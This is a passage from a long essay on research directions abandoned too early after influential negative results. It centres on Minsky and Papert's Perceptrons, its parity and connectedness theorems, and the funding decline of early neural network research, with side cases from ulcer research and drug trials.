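# Premature closure of research directions after influential negative results

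## What counts as the premature closure of a research direction

A research direction is a line of work that several groups pursue with a shared approach, such as building intelligent machines out of artificial neurons or treating an illness as an infection. Researchers regularly drop directions, often for good reason. Closure is premature when they drop a direction because a theorem, an experiment or a critical report appears to show that it cannot work, and years later the same direction achieves what had seemed out of reach.

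The standard example in artificial intelligence is research on neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. Many accounts blame the closure on Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969), which proved limits on a simple kind of network. Whether the book deserves the blame depends on the historical record and on what counts as a closure, a limit and a cause.

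### The terms, in one invented example

Suppose that in 1990 a dozen groups are trying to find leaks in buried water pipes by listening for them. One group publishes a proof that a single microphone clamped to a uniform pipe cannot tell a leak ten metres to its left from one ten metres to its right, because the same sound arrives from both. This is a *limitation result*, which is a published theorem, failed experiment or critique to the effect that an approach cannot do something, or did not do it when tried.

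The *scope* of a limitation result is the exact class of systems, sizes and conditions it covers. The proof covers one microphone on one uniform pipe. With two microphones, the sound reaches the nearer one first, and the delay reveals the position of the leak. Everyone in the field knows this in 1990, but measuring the delay takes two clocks that agree to about a thousandth of a second, and nobody can build such a pair cheaply. So readers shorten the theorem to "sound cannot locate leaks", funders turn to ground radar, and within five years only two groups still listen to pipes.

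In 2010 cheap synchronised clocks arrive, and a group with two microphones locates leaks to within a couple of metres. Researchers return to the direction in earnest, which is a *reopening*. Because the direction did what its critics had ruled out, its abandonment in the 1990s was a *premature closure*. If several groups had tried two microphones with good clocks and still failed, it would have been a *justified closure*, the abandonment of a direction that has stayed unproductive when people tried it again. This definition requires another try, so if nobody goes back, nobody can tell whether the closure was premature or justified. Many abandoned directions are presumably in that state.

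By 2010 the water companies own radar vans, train their crews on radar and write radar into their contracts, and they keep buying it although their original reason for preferring it no longer holds. This is *lock-in*, in which an early choice of direction keeps shaping later work after the reasons for it are gone. Olazaran describes how this happens in science, writing that once a controversy closes, "time runs against the losers". The winning view becomes established in institutions, people forget there was a dispute, and the losing side finds it harder each year to make its arguments seem plausible.

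Olazaran uses "closure" more broadly, to mean the end of a controversy, with winners and losers, whoever was right. Like other sociologists of science, he holds that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of the closure and so cannot explain it. One need not go that far, since whether the two microphones find the leak does not depend on who won the argument. But nobody in 1990 could have known the result of 2010, so a closure can be premature even if everyone involved acted sensibly.

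Doubting an approach also doesn't oblige anyone to stop working on it. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished whether to accept a theory from whether to pursue it. *Rationally warranted promise*, a recent philosophical paper, refines this distinction and treats it in economic terms. A pipe engineer in 1990 could reasonably have expected listening to fail and still thought it worth one grant in ten.

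### What a theorem, a failed experiment and a critical report can show

A theorem proves its conclusion only where its assumptions hold. More money or better engineering will not overturn it, so disagreements about a theorem are usually about whether the approach people care about meets those assumptions. In the pipe example, the later group works outside the proof's assumptions, and nobody ever refutes the proof.

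A failed experiment shows that a particular set-up, at a particular scale and level of skill, did not work. *Position* (2024), an essay that urges machine-learning researchers to publish more of their failures, defines a negative result as a failure to reject the usual null hypothesis, typically that a new method does no better than the old one. But failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it, because an experiment that is too small, or an instrument that cannot detect the effect, produces the same result as an effect that does not exist.

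In a well-known case from 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people and reported none. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that turned out to be the major cause of peptic ulcers. Palmer's large sample could not make up for a flawed method. His stain was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria, and a 1940 paper that he cited had pointed to the problem, as Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) recount in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*.

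A critical report reviews a whole field's record and usually advises someone on how to respond. It can show that results have fallen short of promises or that the money would do more elsewhere, but not that an approach will never work, because some versions have not been built. If a committee tells the water companies in 1994 that four years of listening have produced no usable device, it is right, but it has learned nothing about what cheap clocks would change. A report may still redirect money faster than a theorem does, because the people who commission it often control a budget. Readers are most likely to close a direction wrongly when they confuse the kinds of negative result, and treat a theorem as if it covered a whole field or a report as if it proved that an approach cannot work.

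### Four tests for a genuine case

A good story about a neglected idea is easy to tell, and a genuine premature closure has to meet four conditions:

1. The direction was active when the limitation result appeared.
2. Researchers or funders read the result as a verdict on the direction, beyond the systems in its scope.
3. Effort fell afterwards, and fell partly because of the result.
4. The direction later achieved what people had taken the result to rule out.

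The last condition can lead to a dispute over whether the later success came from the same approach. In 2010, the group that proved the single-microphone theorem can say that using two microphones is a different approach and, correctly, that they were right about their own. The test therefore depends on what people concluded in 1990. The later success contradicts their conclusion if they decided that sound fails, but not if they decided only that single microphones fail.

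Causation is the hardest condition to establish because many other things can shrink a field at the same time, such as a rival method that starts to work, a shift in budgets, or researchers' own disappointment. Critics also tend to target directions already in trouble, so a decline that follows a critique may have begun before it.

Palmer's 1954 study shows how a case can fail to qualify as premature closure. Philosophers of science had used it for years as a model of how one misleading result can sidetrack a community, and a history by Fukuda and colleagues (Marshall among them) compared its effect on stomach bacteriology to freezing in ice. Radomski and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcer and analysed 162 of them. Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in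 detail, while 145 contained words built on "acid". A broader search found ten ulcer papers containing a word that began with "bacter" in those eleven years and thirteen in the eleven years after, so the counts give no sign that Palmer's study ended an active line of research.

Researchers had turned elsewhere for other reasons. Early claims to have found the microbe responsible had failed to replicate, a new operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion seemed to work, and wartime doctors were blaming stress. The ulcer case therefore meets the criterion of later success but not that of prior activity, so the claim that Palmer's result caused the closure mostly fails. However, the search covered only English-language papers, PubMed holds few articles from the early 1940s, and Radomski and colleagues did not count citations of Palmer because the data for the period are too sparse.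 The bacterial idea may have had a real following earlier in the century and lost it before the period they searched.

Their own standard is stricter than the one above because it requires misleading results to be the *primary* cause of the abandonment. They doubt that many cases will meet it, because most premature rejections leave a community divided rather than unanimous. "Partly" is a less strict standard, but meeting it still requires evidence that the decline would have been smaller without the result.

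Drug development provides an example of such evidence. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) used records of every clinical drug project from 1997 to 2014 and focused on phase II, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. He compared how often firms dropped a project after a competitor's failure with how often they dropped similar projects at the same stage without such news. When the failed drug shared both its disease market and its underlying technology with a firm's own project, firms more than doubled their termination rate. The rate rose by 18% when only the technology was shared, and there was no average effect when only the market was shared. This pattern suggests that firms were learning about the technology from the failure, and Krieger ran further checks to rule out that the paired projects were failing at the same time because of the same flaw. The total effect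 was modest. He estimates that without it, phase II trials would have run for 3.7% more project-quarters.

A historian of a single field has almost none of these advantages, because there is only one direction and one critique, with no dated register of projects and no comparable field that the critique left unaffected. The historian has to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether effort was already falling, what funders wrote at the time, and whether people who never encountered the critique carried on. Even Krieger's method cannot settle the last test, because no one can observe how a terminated drug would have done in the next trial.

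### Two errors

Anyone who decides which research continues can err by dropping a good line of work or by persisting with a bad one. The labels Type I and Type II can be confusing here because they depend on the null hypothesis. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, call rejecting a good project a Type I error, while a researcher whose null hypothesis is "this project is worthless" would call it Type II.

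Their model explains why the errors trade off. Each reviewer approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with a lower probability *p*₂. Under a lenient rule, a project goes ahead if either of two reviewers approves it, so a good one survives with probability *p*₁(2 − *p*₁). Under a strict rule both must approve, and the probability is *p*₁². The same formulas with *p*₂ give the fate of bad projects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones:

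| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two pairs, each pair unanimous | 87% | 17% |

Switching from the lenient rule to the strict one removes most of the bad projects but also a third of the good ones. With these figures, and if one project in five is good, the lenient rule is better once the gain from a good project is a little over five times the loss from a bad one. A field with rare but very large successes should therefore tolerate many failures.

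Both errors can fall together, as in the last row of the table, if someone pays for up to four reviews instead of one. Sah and Stiglitz prove that enough layers of this sort would screen perfectly and that only cost prevents this. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) calculates how large reviewing bodies should be when each evaluation costs money.

The formulas multiply the reviewers' probabilities together, which assumes that their mistakes are independent. Suppose a misread theorem makes every reviewer as sceptical of a good project as of a bad one, so that each approves it 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the strict rule lets the project through 9% of the time and the lenient rule 51%. If all the reviewers took their scepticism from the same summary, their mistakes coincide, and the lenient rule's approval rate falls towards 30%. A famous negative result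 can have this effect on a field that appears to have many independent judges.

### Neural networks and alignment in brief

A neural network consists of many simple *units* that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a *weight*, which multiplies any number passing along it. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, and in the simplest design described by The Open University, it produces an output only if the total exceeds a fixed *threshold*. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both weights set to 1. It responds only when both inputs are 1 if the threshold is 1.5, but lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it respond when at least one input is 1.

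Designers arrange units in *layers*. Data enters at the input layer, the answer leaves at the output layer, and any layers in between are called hidden. In *training*, as Olazaran explains, one assembles a representative set of inputs with their correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets an answer wrong. In the rival symbolic approach to artificial intelligence, people write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. A network's adjustable weights and thresholds are its *parameters*. A network with three inputs, four hidden units and one output unit has 21 parameters (sixteen weights and five thresholds), while large language models have billions. Training the output layer is fairly easy because the examples include its correct outputs. Much of the history concerns how to train the hidden units, for which the examples give no correct outputs.

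*Alignment* researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers do not write a network's behaviour line by line. They reward whatever scores well on examples, and a system can score well after learning something they did not want, such as telling people what they like to hear. Some researchers use human judgements to design better training signals. Others try to work out what a network computes internally, test for bad behaviour that ordinary use would not reveal, or look for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. Much of the evidence comes from particular models of a particular size. A method that fails on one of them may never work or may only need a larger model, and a method that succeeds may stop working on a stronger one.

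## How a result about one machine became a verdict on neural networks

The theorems apply only to the perceptron, a design in which only one layer of weights can change, but people later cited them as evidence against neural networks as a whole.

### Rosenblatt's machine and its learning theorem

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, joined the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo after his doctorate in 1956, and towards the end of the decade his group there built the Mark 1 perceptron, a machine that filled a room. Olazaran describes its three groups of units. The first was a "retina" of 400 photocells. Random, permanent wiring connected these to 512 *association units*, each of which took signals from at most 40 photocells and fired when those signals reached a threshold. Eight *response units* gave the machine's answers by adding up weighted signals from the association units and firing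 if the total was high enough. Only these weights could change, and each was a potentiometer with its own motor.

An association unit is therefore a fixed *feature detector* that responds to some small pattern of light, whether or not that pattern is useful. A response unit takes a weighted vote among the detectors.

The training rule changes the weights only after a mistake. If the response unit does not fire when it should, the rule adds a fixed step to the weight of every active detector. If the unit fires when it should not, the rule subtracts the same step from those weights. Suppose a response unit has two detectors with signals x₁ and x₂, both weights at 0, a threshold of 0.5 and a step of 1, and the trainer wants it to fire when at least one detector is active. The pattern (1, 0) gives a total of 0, so the unit does not fire and the first weight rises to 1. The pattern (0, 1) raises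 the second weight to 1 in the same way. The unit now responds correctly to all four patterns, so the weights stop changing.

In 1960 Rosenblatt published a proof of the *perceptron convergence theorem*. It guarantees that if some setting of the weights classifies every pattern correctly, the training rule will reach such a setting in finite time. This holds for any starting weights and any order of the patterns, as long as every pattern keeps recurring.

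The theorem guarantees nothing if no correct setting exists. This is the case for *exclusive-or*, where the unit should fire when exactly one detector is active. The first two patterns raise both weights to 1 as before. Then (1, 1) gives a total of 2, the unit fires wrongly, both weights drop back to 0, and the cycle starts again. Other weights and thresholds fail too. Each weight alone must exceed the threshold, and the threshold cannot be negative, because the unit must stay silent on (0, 0). The two weights together then also exceed the threshold, so the unit fires on (1, 1).

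The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that the learning rule will find correct weights if they exist, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Minsky and Papert (1969) point out in *Perceptrons* that a real machine has finitely many weight settings, so it could also find a correct one by trying them all. The rule's value therefore depends on how much faster it is than this search, and they describe geometric tasks on which the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

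### What a perceptron can represent

Minsky and Papert worked at MIT and belonged to the rival symbolic school. Before asking how a perceptron learns, they wanted to know which classifications it could achieve with some setting of its weights. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), they reported that they could find nothing on this question in the large perceptron literature.

Minsky and Papert's machine is a tidied version of Rosenblatt's. The retina has N points, each lit (1) or dark (0). Detectors φ₁, φ₂ and so on each inspect some of the points and output 1 or 0. The machine answers yes if α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … exceeds a threshold θ, where the α's are the weights. If the detectors can be anything, the definition excludes nothing, because one detector could compute the answer by itself. As they write, "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory."

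*Perceptrons* mainly restricts a perceptron's *order*, the largest number of points that any one detector connects to. The order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can do it. The restriction fitted Rosenblatt's practice, since a Mark 1 detector connected to at most a tenth of the retina and many of his other designs used about ten connections per detector.

Some tasks that look hard turn out to have low order. A figure is convex unless some unlit point lies between two lit ones, so detectors that inspect three points are enough. Recognising that exactly M points are lit takes only order 2. Each lit point adds 2M − 1 to a total, and each pair of lit points subtracts 2. If n points are lit, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is 2Mn − n². The pairs make this a parabola in n instead of a straight line, and it reaches its peak of M² only when n = M.

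### The parity theorem

The theorem that became famous concerns *parity*, or whether the number of lit points is odd. On a retina of N points, parity has order N, so a perceptron that computes it needs at least one detector connected to all N points.

1. **Rewrite the detectors.** Any detector that connects to k points equals a sum of products of at most k of the x's. The detector "exactly one of points 1 and 2 is lit", for instance, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The machine's total is now a weighted sum over single points, pairs, triples and so on up to groups of k, and a group counts only when all its points are lit.
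2. **Average over permutations.** Shuffle the labels of the N points. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, so the shuffled machine is still correct, with a total above θ for odd figures and at or below θ for even ones. Now average the totals over every possible shuffle. An average of numbers above θ is above θ, and likewise for numbers at or below it, so the averaged machine computes parity too. In the averaged machine all single points share one weight, all pairs share another, and so on.
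3. **Count the groups.** When n points are lit, n single points contribute, then n(n − 1)/2 pairs, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, and so on. The total is therefore a polynomial in n whose highest power is at most nᵏ.
4. **Count the crossings.** The polynomial must be at or below θ at n = 0, above it at 1, at or below it at 2, and so on up to N. (Where an even count gives exactly θ, raising θ very slightly breaks the tie.) It therefore crosses the level θ between every two neighbouring counts, which makes N crossings. A polynomial of degree k crosses a level at most k times, so k is at least N. No detector can connect to more than N points, so the order is exactly N.

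For three points, one formula that works is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃ > ½.

| Lit points | Single points | Pairs | Triples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 |

Without the last term, the total for three lit points would be −3. Changing the weights for points and pairs would not fix this, because a parabola changes direction only once and the total has to go up, down and up again.

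The formula extends to any number of points N, with weights 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, but the growth of the weights is a second difficulty. Minsky and Papert prove that a parity machine built from such products needs every possible product, and that the weights must grow at this exponential rate. With twenty points, the machine already needs about a million detectors, and its largest weight is 524,288 times its smallest. They argue that no simple analogue device could store the range of weights needed for retinas much larger than that. The Mark 1 stored its weights in analogue form, as the positions of potentiometers.

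### Connectedness

The other well-known theorem concerns *connectedness*. A figure is connected if one can travel between any two of its lit squares through lit squares that share an edge. No fixed order is enough to detect this, because the number of points that some detector must connect to grows with the size of the retina. For a 100-by-100 retina whose opposite edges join up, Minsky and Papert put this number at many hundreds.

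One of their proofs, based on an idea of the engineer David Huffman, reduces the problem to parity. In a stairwell with a light switch on every floor, flipping any one switch turns the lamp on or off. If the lamp starts off, the current has an unbroken path exactly when the number of flipped switches is odd. The proof uses a drawing that works the same way. Each adjustable piece depends on a single input point, and whether the drawing is connected depends on whether the number of lit inputs is odd. A perceptron of order k that recognised connected figures could therefore also compute parity using detectors that each depend on at most k inputs. But parity needs a detector that depends on all the inputs, and a larger retina has room for drawings with more of them, so k cannot stay fixed as the retina grows.

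A simpler proof shows that *diameter-limited* perceptrons, whose detectors each cover only a small circle, cannot always tell whether a figure is connected. It uses a long figure in two pieces, which become joined if either end is altered but stay separate if both are. For the machine to classify these figures correctly, its total must rise from below the threshold to above it when either end alone is altered. Because no detector reaches both ends, altering both adds the two increases together, and the machine wrongly classifies a figure in two pieces as connected. The argument is the same as the one for exclusive-or.

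A conventional program that traces the figure step by step solves the problem easily. The 1967 paper proves that a simple serial machine needs little more than 2 log₂ N squares of memory for a retina of N points, or about 17 for one the size of the Mark 1's. Olazaran considers this comparison one of the strongest moves in the dispute because it put the digital computer and symbolic AI on the critics' side.

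### What a second layer changes

Both theorems concern a single weighted vote over detectors that each depend on only a limited part of the input. A network with two threshold units between the inputs and the output can compute exclusive-or. The first unit, h₁, fires if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, the second, h₂, fires if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, and the output fires if h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.5.

| Inputs | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
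|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is consistent with the parity theorem, because both hidden units connect to both points. It also shows that the popular summary of the book, that perceptrons cannot compute exclusive-or, is inaccurate. Exclusive-or has order 2 in Minsky and Papert's terms, so only perceptrons of order 1 are unable to compute it.

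The same trick works for any number of points, N, with N hidden units. The first unit fires if at least one point is lit, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For twenty points this takes twenty hidden units and no weight larger than 1, instead of a million detectors and a weight of half a million. Minsky and Papert devoted a short section of their 1967 paper to layered machines of this kind, named after A. Gamba, who had proposed them, and noted that such machines solve parity neatly. They thought connectedness would still take an exponentially growing number of units, and offered this as a conjecture in the 1969 book.

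With more layers, a network can compute parity without any unit that connects to every point. One can pair off the points, compute the exclusive-or of each pair with the small network above, pair off the results, and repeat until one result remains. For 400 points this takes 399 copies of the small network in nine rounds. Every step is local, and no unit has more than two inputs.

Researchers knew well before 1969 that layered networks could represent any classification. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 how to build logic circuits from threshold units, and Rosenblatt's 1962 book contained a theorem that a perceptron with enough detectors can solve any classification problem. Two results at the start of Minsky and Papert's own 1967 paper give a short proof. The first is that every yes-or-no function of N points is a threshold on a weighted sum of products. The second is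 that a threshold unit can compute each product by firing only when all the points in that product are lit. A network with one hidden layer can therefore compute any such function, although it may need as many as 2ᴺ hidden units.

Nobody had a way to train the hidden units, for which the examples give no correct outputs. Olazaran shows that neural-network researchers had identified this problem long before the book appeared, but had found no procedure for layered networks with guarantees like those of Rosenblatt's.

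### The "intuitive judgement"

The theorems therefore left open whether anyone could train a layered network to do something useful. Minsky and Papert address this question in one short passage near the end of the book. They list the perceptron's attractions, including its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as a kind of parallel computation, and see no reason to expect a machine with many layers to share them. They then call it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They add that someone may discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason why nobody has found one.

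Minsky and Papert gave no theorem or experiment to support the judgement, which they labelled as intuition and asked others to test. Olazaran calls the passage a monument to rhetoric and considers the hedge a calculated insurance policy against later accusations that they had declared learning in layered networks impossible. A more charitable reading is that, as mathematicians, they carefully separated what they had proved from what they suspected.

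By 1971 Minsky and Papert were less cautious. Their part of that year's report of Project MAC, the MIT computing programme, which they reissued as *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972), describes the Gamba machine as a threshold function of many threshold functions, which makes it a network with a hidden layer. "Virtually nothing is known about the computational capabilities of this latter kind of machine," they wrote, adding that they believed it could do little more than a low-order perceptron. They did not repeat their call for research, and their readers included the military agencies that paid for the work. Their belief is also hard to reconcile with the 1967 paper, in which the same kind of machine solves parity, the task that demands the highest order. They may have been thinking of geometric tasks such as connectedness, for which they expected the number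 of units to explode.

*Perceptrons* proved negative theorems about perceptrons of limited order. It also reviewed the field harshly, dismissing most writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value" and the results of hundreds of projects as generally disappointing, with machines that did well on simple problems but deteriorated quickly on harder ones. Its negative view of layered machines was a guess. A reader who remembered only that two mathematicians had proved perceptrons inadequate could easily give the review and the guess the same authority as the theorems.

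### The objections and the defence

H. D. Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* in 1970 and objected first to its scope. He thought the title "seriously misleading" because an enthusiast would not regard the simple perceptron as typical. Rosenblatt's group had studied it first because it was the easiest to analyse, but was more interested in machines with several layers, feedback and connections within a layer. Block wrote that the group had taken the simple perceptron for a "temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert had treated it as the "final structure". He admitted that work on four-layer machines had been difficult, but expected much of them once the mathematical tools were available.

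His other objection was that parity and connectedness are poor tests of a model of perception, because people fail them too. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and readers can hardly tell by eye which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. This is a fair defence of Rosenblatt, who wanted to model human perception, but it does not help an engineer who needs a machine to do the task. Olazaran notes that neural-network researchers have tended to invoke the brain when their machines are in trouble and to forget about it when the machines work.

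Bernard Widrow, a Stanford engineer who had developed a similar learning machine, the adaline, at the same time as Rosenblatt, was blunter when Olazaran interviewed him. He thought the mathematics was good but accused Minsky and Papert of defining the perceptron "sufficiently narrowly so that they could prove that it couldn't do anything". He said his group had been working with far more sophisticated structures, which made the results "pretty much irrelevant". Widrow was recalling events from some twenty years earlier, and Olazaran's own account weakens his claim. Widrow's larger machines, the madalines, also had only one layer of adjustable weights, and by 1969 he had moved on to signal processing.

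In 1990, Widrow and his colleague Michael Lehr argued that the limitation was an advantage. They reasoned that a unit that cannot represent every function is less able to memorise its examples and so more likely to handle new ones correctly.

Minsky and Papert defended their narrow definition by arguing that locality is what makes a parallel machine interesting. Such a machine divides a problem among many simple detectors, each working on a small part, and combines their results in a simple way. If some detectors must connect to the whole retina, the division achieves nothing. Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton, whom Olazaran quotes, compare this with a sorting program, which would be of little use if it had to be rewritten for every new length of list.

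This defence answers the complaint that the restriction was arbitrary, since Rosenblatt's detectors were also local and the theorems describe machines that people were building. It does not extend the theorems to networks with many layers, where every unit can be local while the network takes in the entire retina, as in the chain of exclusive-ors. Nobody could train such a network in 1969, so the disagreement was about whether anyone ever would, and neither side had more than an expectation about that.

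### From theorem to verdict

Olazaran argues that the results in *Perceptrons* about single-layer perceptrons did not logically extend to neural networks in general, but that researchers extended them anyway. Symbolic AI researchers treated the perceptron's failures on parity and connectedness as decisive arguments against the whole approach. Rosenblatt, who had written repeatedly about his machine's trouble with connectedness, saw the same failures as a reason to build more complex machines. The word "perceptron" probably added to the confusion, because Rosenblatt's group used it for a whole family of networks, including layered ones, while most of the book's theorems concern only one type.

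Papert conceded in 1988, when neural networks were popular again, that the field had taken *Perceptrons* as a proof that they were "universally bad". He blamed a scientific culture in which people wanted global judgements of mechanisms, and said that more than half of the book described things perceptrons could do. The book's proofs that low-order perceptrons can recognise convex figures and circles partly support this claim. In *One AI or Many?* he tells the story as a fairy tale, in which he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White and their book is the weapon.

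Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote in 1989 that Minsky and Papert had themselves drawn "sweeping conclusions" about the entire field and actively spread them. Grossberg had his own grievances, because his work had met with what he called indifference and hostility. The 1971 remark on Gamba machines still supports his account, because in it Minsky and Papert extended their pessimism to layered networks, in writing and without a proof.

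Most of this testimony about how people read the book comes from the 1980s, when everyone involved had a reputation to protect. It supports the claim that the result became a verdict on neural networks as a whole, but it doesn't establish how many researchers drew that conclusion in 1970, or how many had already drawn it without the book. A sign from closer to the time is a 1976 paper by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI. They cited as evidence for their own approach "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligent activity might come about.

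Minsky later complained in an interview about the opposite error. He said a "false rumor" had convinced his colleagues that networks with many layers were free of the old limits, so nobody was studying what such networks cannot do. The theorems still stand, because the layered networks that later succeeded were outside their scope.

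## How money and people left neural networks, and what part the 1969 book played

Olazaran interviewed people who had built the early neural network machines or paid for them, and the dates he collected put much of the decline before the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. In the popular story, the book showed that neural networks could not work, and the money moved to symbolic AI. In a typical account from 1988, which Olazaran quotes, Rosenblatt had oversold his machine and the book was followed by "an almost total shift in research funding". Minsky said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had come out by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

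| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1958 | The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) announces that it is paying for Rosenblatt's perceptron |
| April 1960 | The US Army starts paying for Minos, a similar machine at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) |
| 1961 | Minsky and, separately, J. K. Hawkins publish on the limits of single-layer machines |
| 1963 | Papert joins Minsky at MIT, and they begin their book |
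| About 1965 | Widrow's group at Stanford University turns to signal processing |
| January 1966 | The Army's last Minos contract ends |
| 1969 | *Perceptrons* appears |
| July 1971 | Rosenblatt dies |

### Two of the three main groups had already stopped

Minos began around 1959, when Rosenblatt visited SRI looking for engineers who could make a cheap adjustable weight, and Charles Rosen and A. E. Brain took up the problem. Their machine stored 6,600 weights in magnetic cores, more than any other early machine, and they tried it on military map symbols and aerial photographs of tanks. Like Rosenblatt's machine, it had only one layer of trainable weights. Nils Nilsson, who worked on the theory, tried to train a second layer but made little progress. Rosen remembered that "research money was running out" and that each small improvement was harder than the last. The group switched to symbolic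 AI. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught the others the programming language LISP, and it built a mobile robot called Shakey.

Widrow's group had run into the same obstacle. Its machine, the madaline, combined the outputs of several parallel trainable units by majority vote. If the right answer was yes but three of five units output no, the training rule adjusted only the one of those three whose total was closest to a yes, which reversed the majority with the smallest possible change. This worked because the designers had fixed the voting in advance, so they knew what each unit should have output. If the second layer's weights can also change, an error might come from a unit or from the weight applied to its output, and the rule does not determine which.

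In 1962 Widrow reported success with a tiny network of four units and two trainable layers, but he never found a rule that worked reliably on larger ones. He told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". The group's rule for training a single unit, however, was doing very well in other applications. With its threshold removed, a single unit could steer an antenna to ignore a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used the same idea to clean up data sent over telephone lines. About four years before the 1969 book came out, Widrow chose to pursue the single-unit work, and he described the choice as one between something that made him happy and something that frustrated him.

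These groups knew that single-layer machines were weak before the 1969 book appeared. In 1961 Hawkins used exclusive-or as his example and warned that the share of functions a single unit can compute becomes vanishingly small as inputs are added. The share is 14 of 16 with two inputs, 104 of 256 with three, and 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%, with four. He recommended networks with several layers but said that nobody knew how to teach the intermediate ones. Rosenblatt's 1962 book included the training of lower layers in a list of fifteen open problems.

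Minsky's criticism, however, reached the field long before 1969. He and Rosenblatt argued in public at conferences around 1960, and Minsky consulted for SRI a couple of times. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Rosen also recalled that it took a year and a half to two years to sell Shakey to ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew the group had worked on them. If he remembered correctly, some funders were treating perceptrons as discredited by the mid-1960s.

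### What the funders paid for

Rosenblatt kept going on a small budget, funded mainly and possibly only by ONR. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that it could offer $40,000 or $50,000 where ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, an online account of this period, puts the combined 1962 budget of ARPA's computing and behavioural-science programmes at about $11 million, enough for more than two hundred grants of ONR's size.

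Symbolic AI won that money partly with promises. According to the online magazine Technology's Stories, Newell and Simon's bold predictions, which they defended as a duty to warn the public, led ARPA to fund them and other AI pioneers at unprecedented levels for a decade. Claims about Rosenblatt's work were certainly exaggerated too. After the Navy's 1958 announcement, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Large claims were common in both fields but seem to have hurt only neural networks, which weakens the argument that Rosenblatt's exaggerations lost his field its support.

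Denicoff thought Rosenblatt failed to get money from ARPA because he offered science and no large practical benefit. He said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the 1969 book came out, and added, "that I know for a fact". Marshall Yovits, who had run ONR's perceptron grant in its early years, gave another reason, that ONR rarely backed big projects. He also believed that a large machine would have been pointless, because Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period; the means of implementation were not there".

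Both men were defending their own office's decisions some twenty years later, after neural networks had come back into fashion. Denicoff at least conceded that one could argue Rosenblatt would have gone further with more money, but he called this too easy an answer. In his experience, any funding programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress within a few years, and someone always needs one more year.

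Another explanation is the Mansfield Amendment, which KubeDojo dates to 19 November 1969. It required Pentagon-funded research to have a direct military use. At a memorial gathering in July 1971, Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, called him a victim of the amendment. He said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year only a few years before, and that the money had "melted like summer snow".

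O'Brien's figure is several times larger than Denicoff's, and the surviving testimony is not enough to tell which is right. Rosenblatt was also trying to transfer memories between rats and looking for planets around other stars, so O'Brien may have been adding up grants for different projects. O'Brien spoke much closer to the events than Denicoff did, but he was giving a eulogy. The amendment came almost four years after the last Minos contract ended, so it could have affected at most the last twenty months of Rosenblatt's work. It was part of a longer slowdown in the growth of American science funding that began in about 1965.

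Rosenblatt spent those months on a machine named Tobermory, after a talking cat in a Saki story. It was supposed to see a mouse cross the room, hear it squeak and identify it aloud as a mouse. He died in a boating accident on his forty-third birthday, leaving a room full of equipment at Cornell. Block's 1970 review remained the group's formal reply to the book.

### Whether the book caused the verdict

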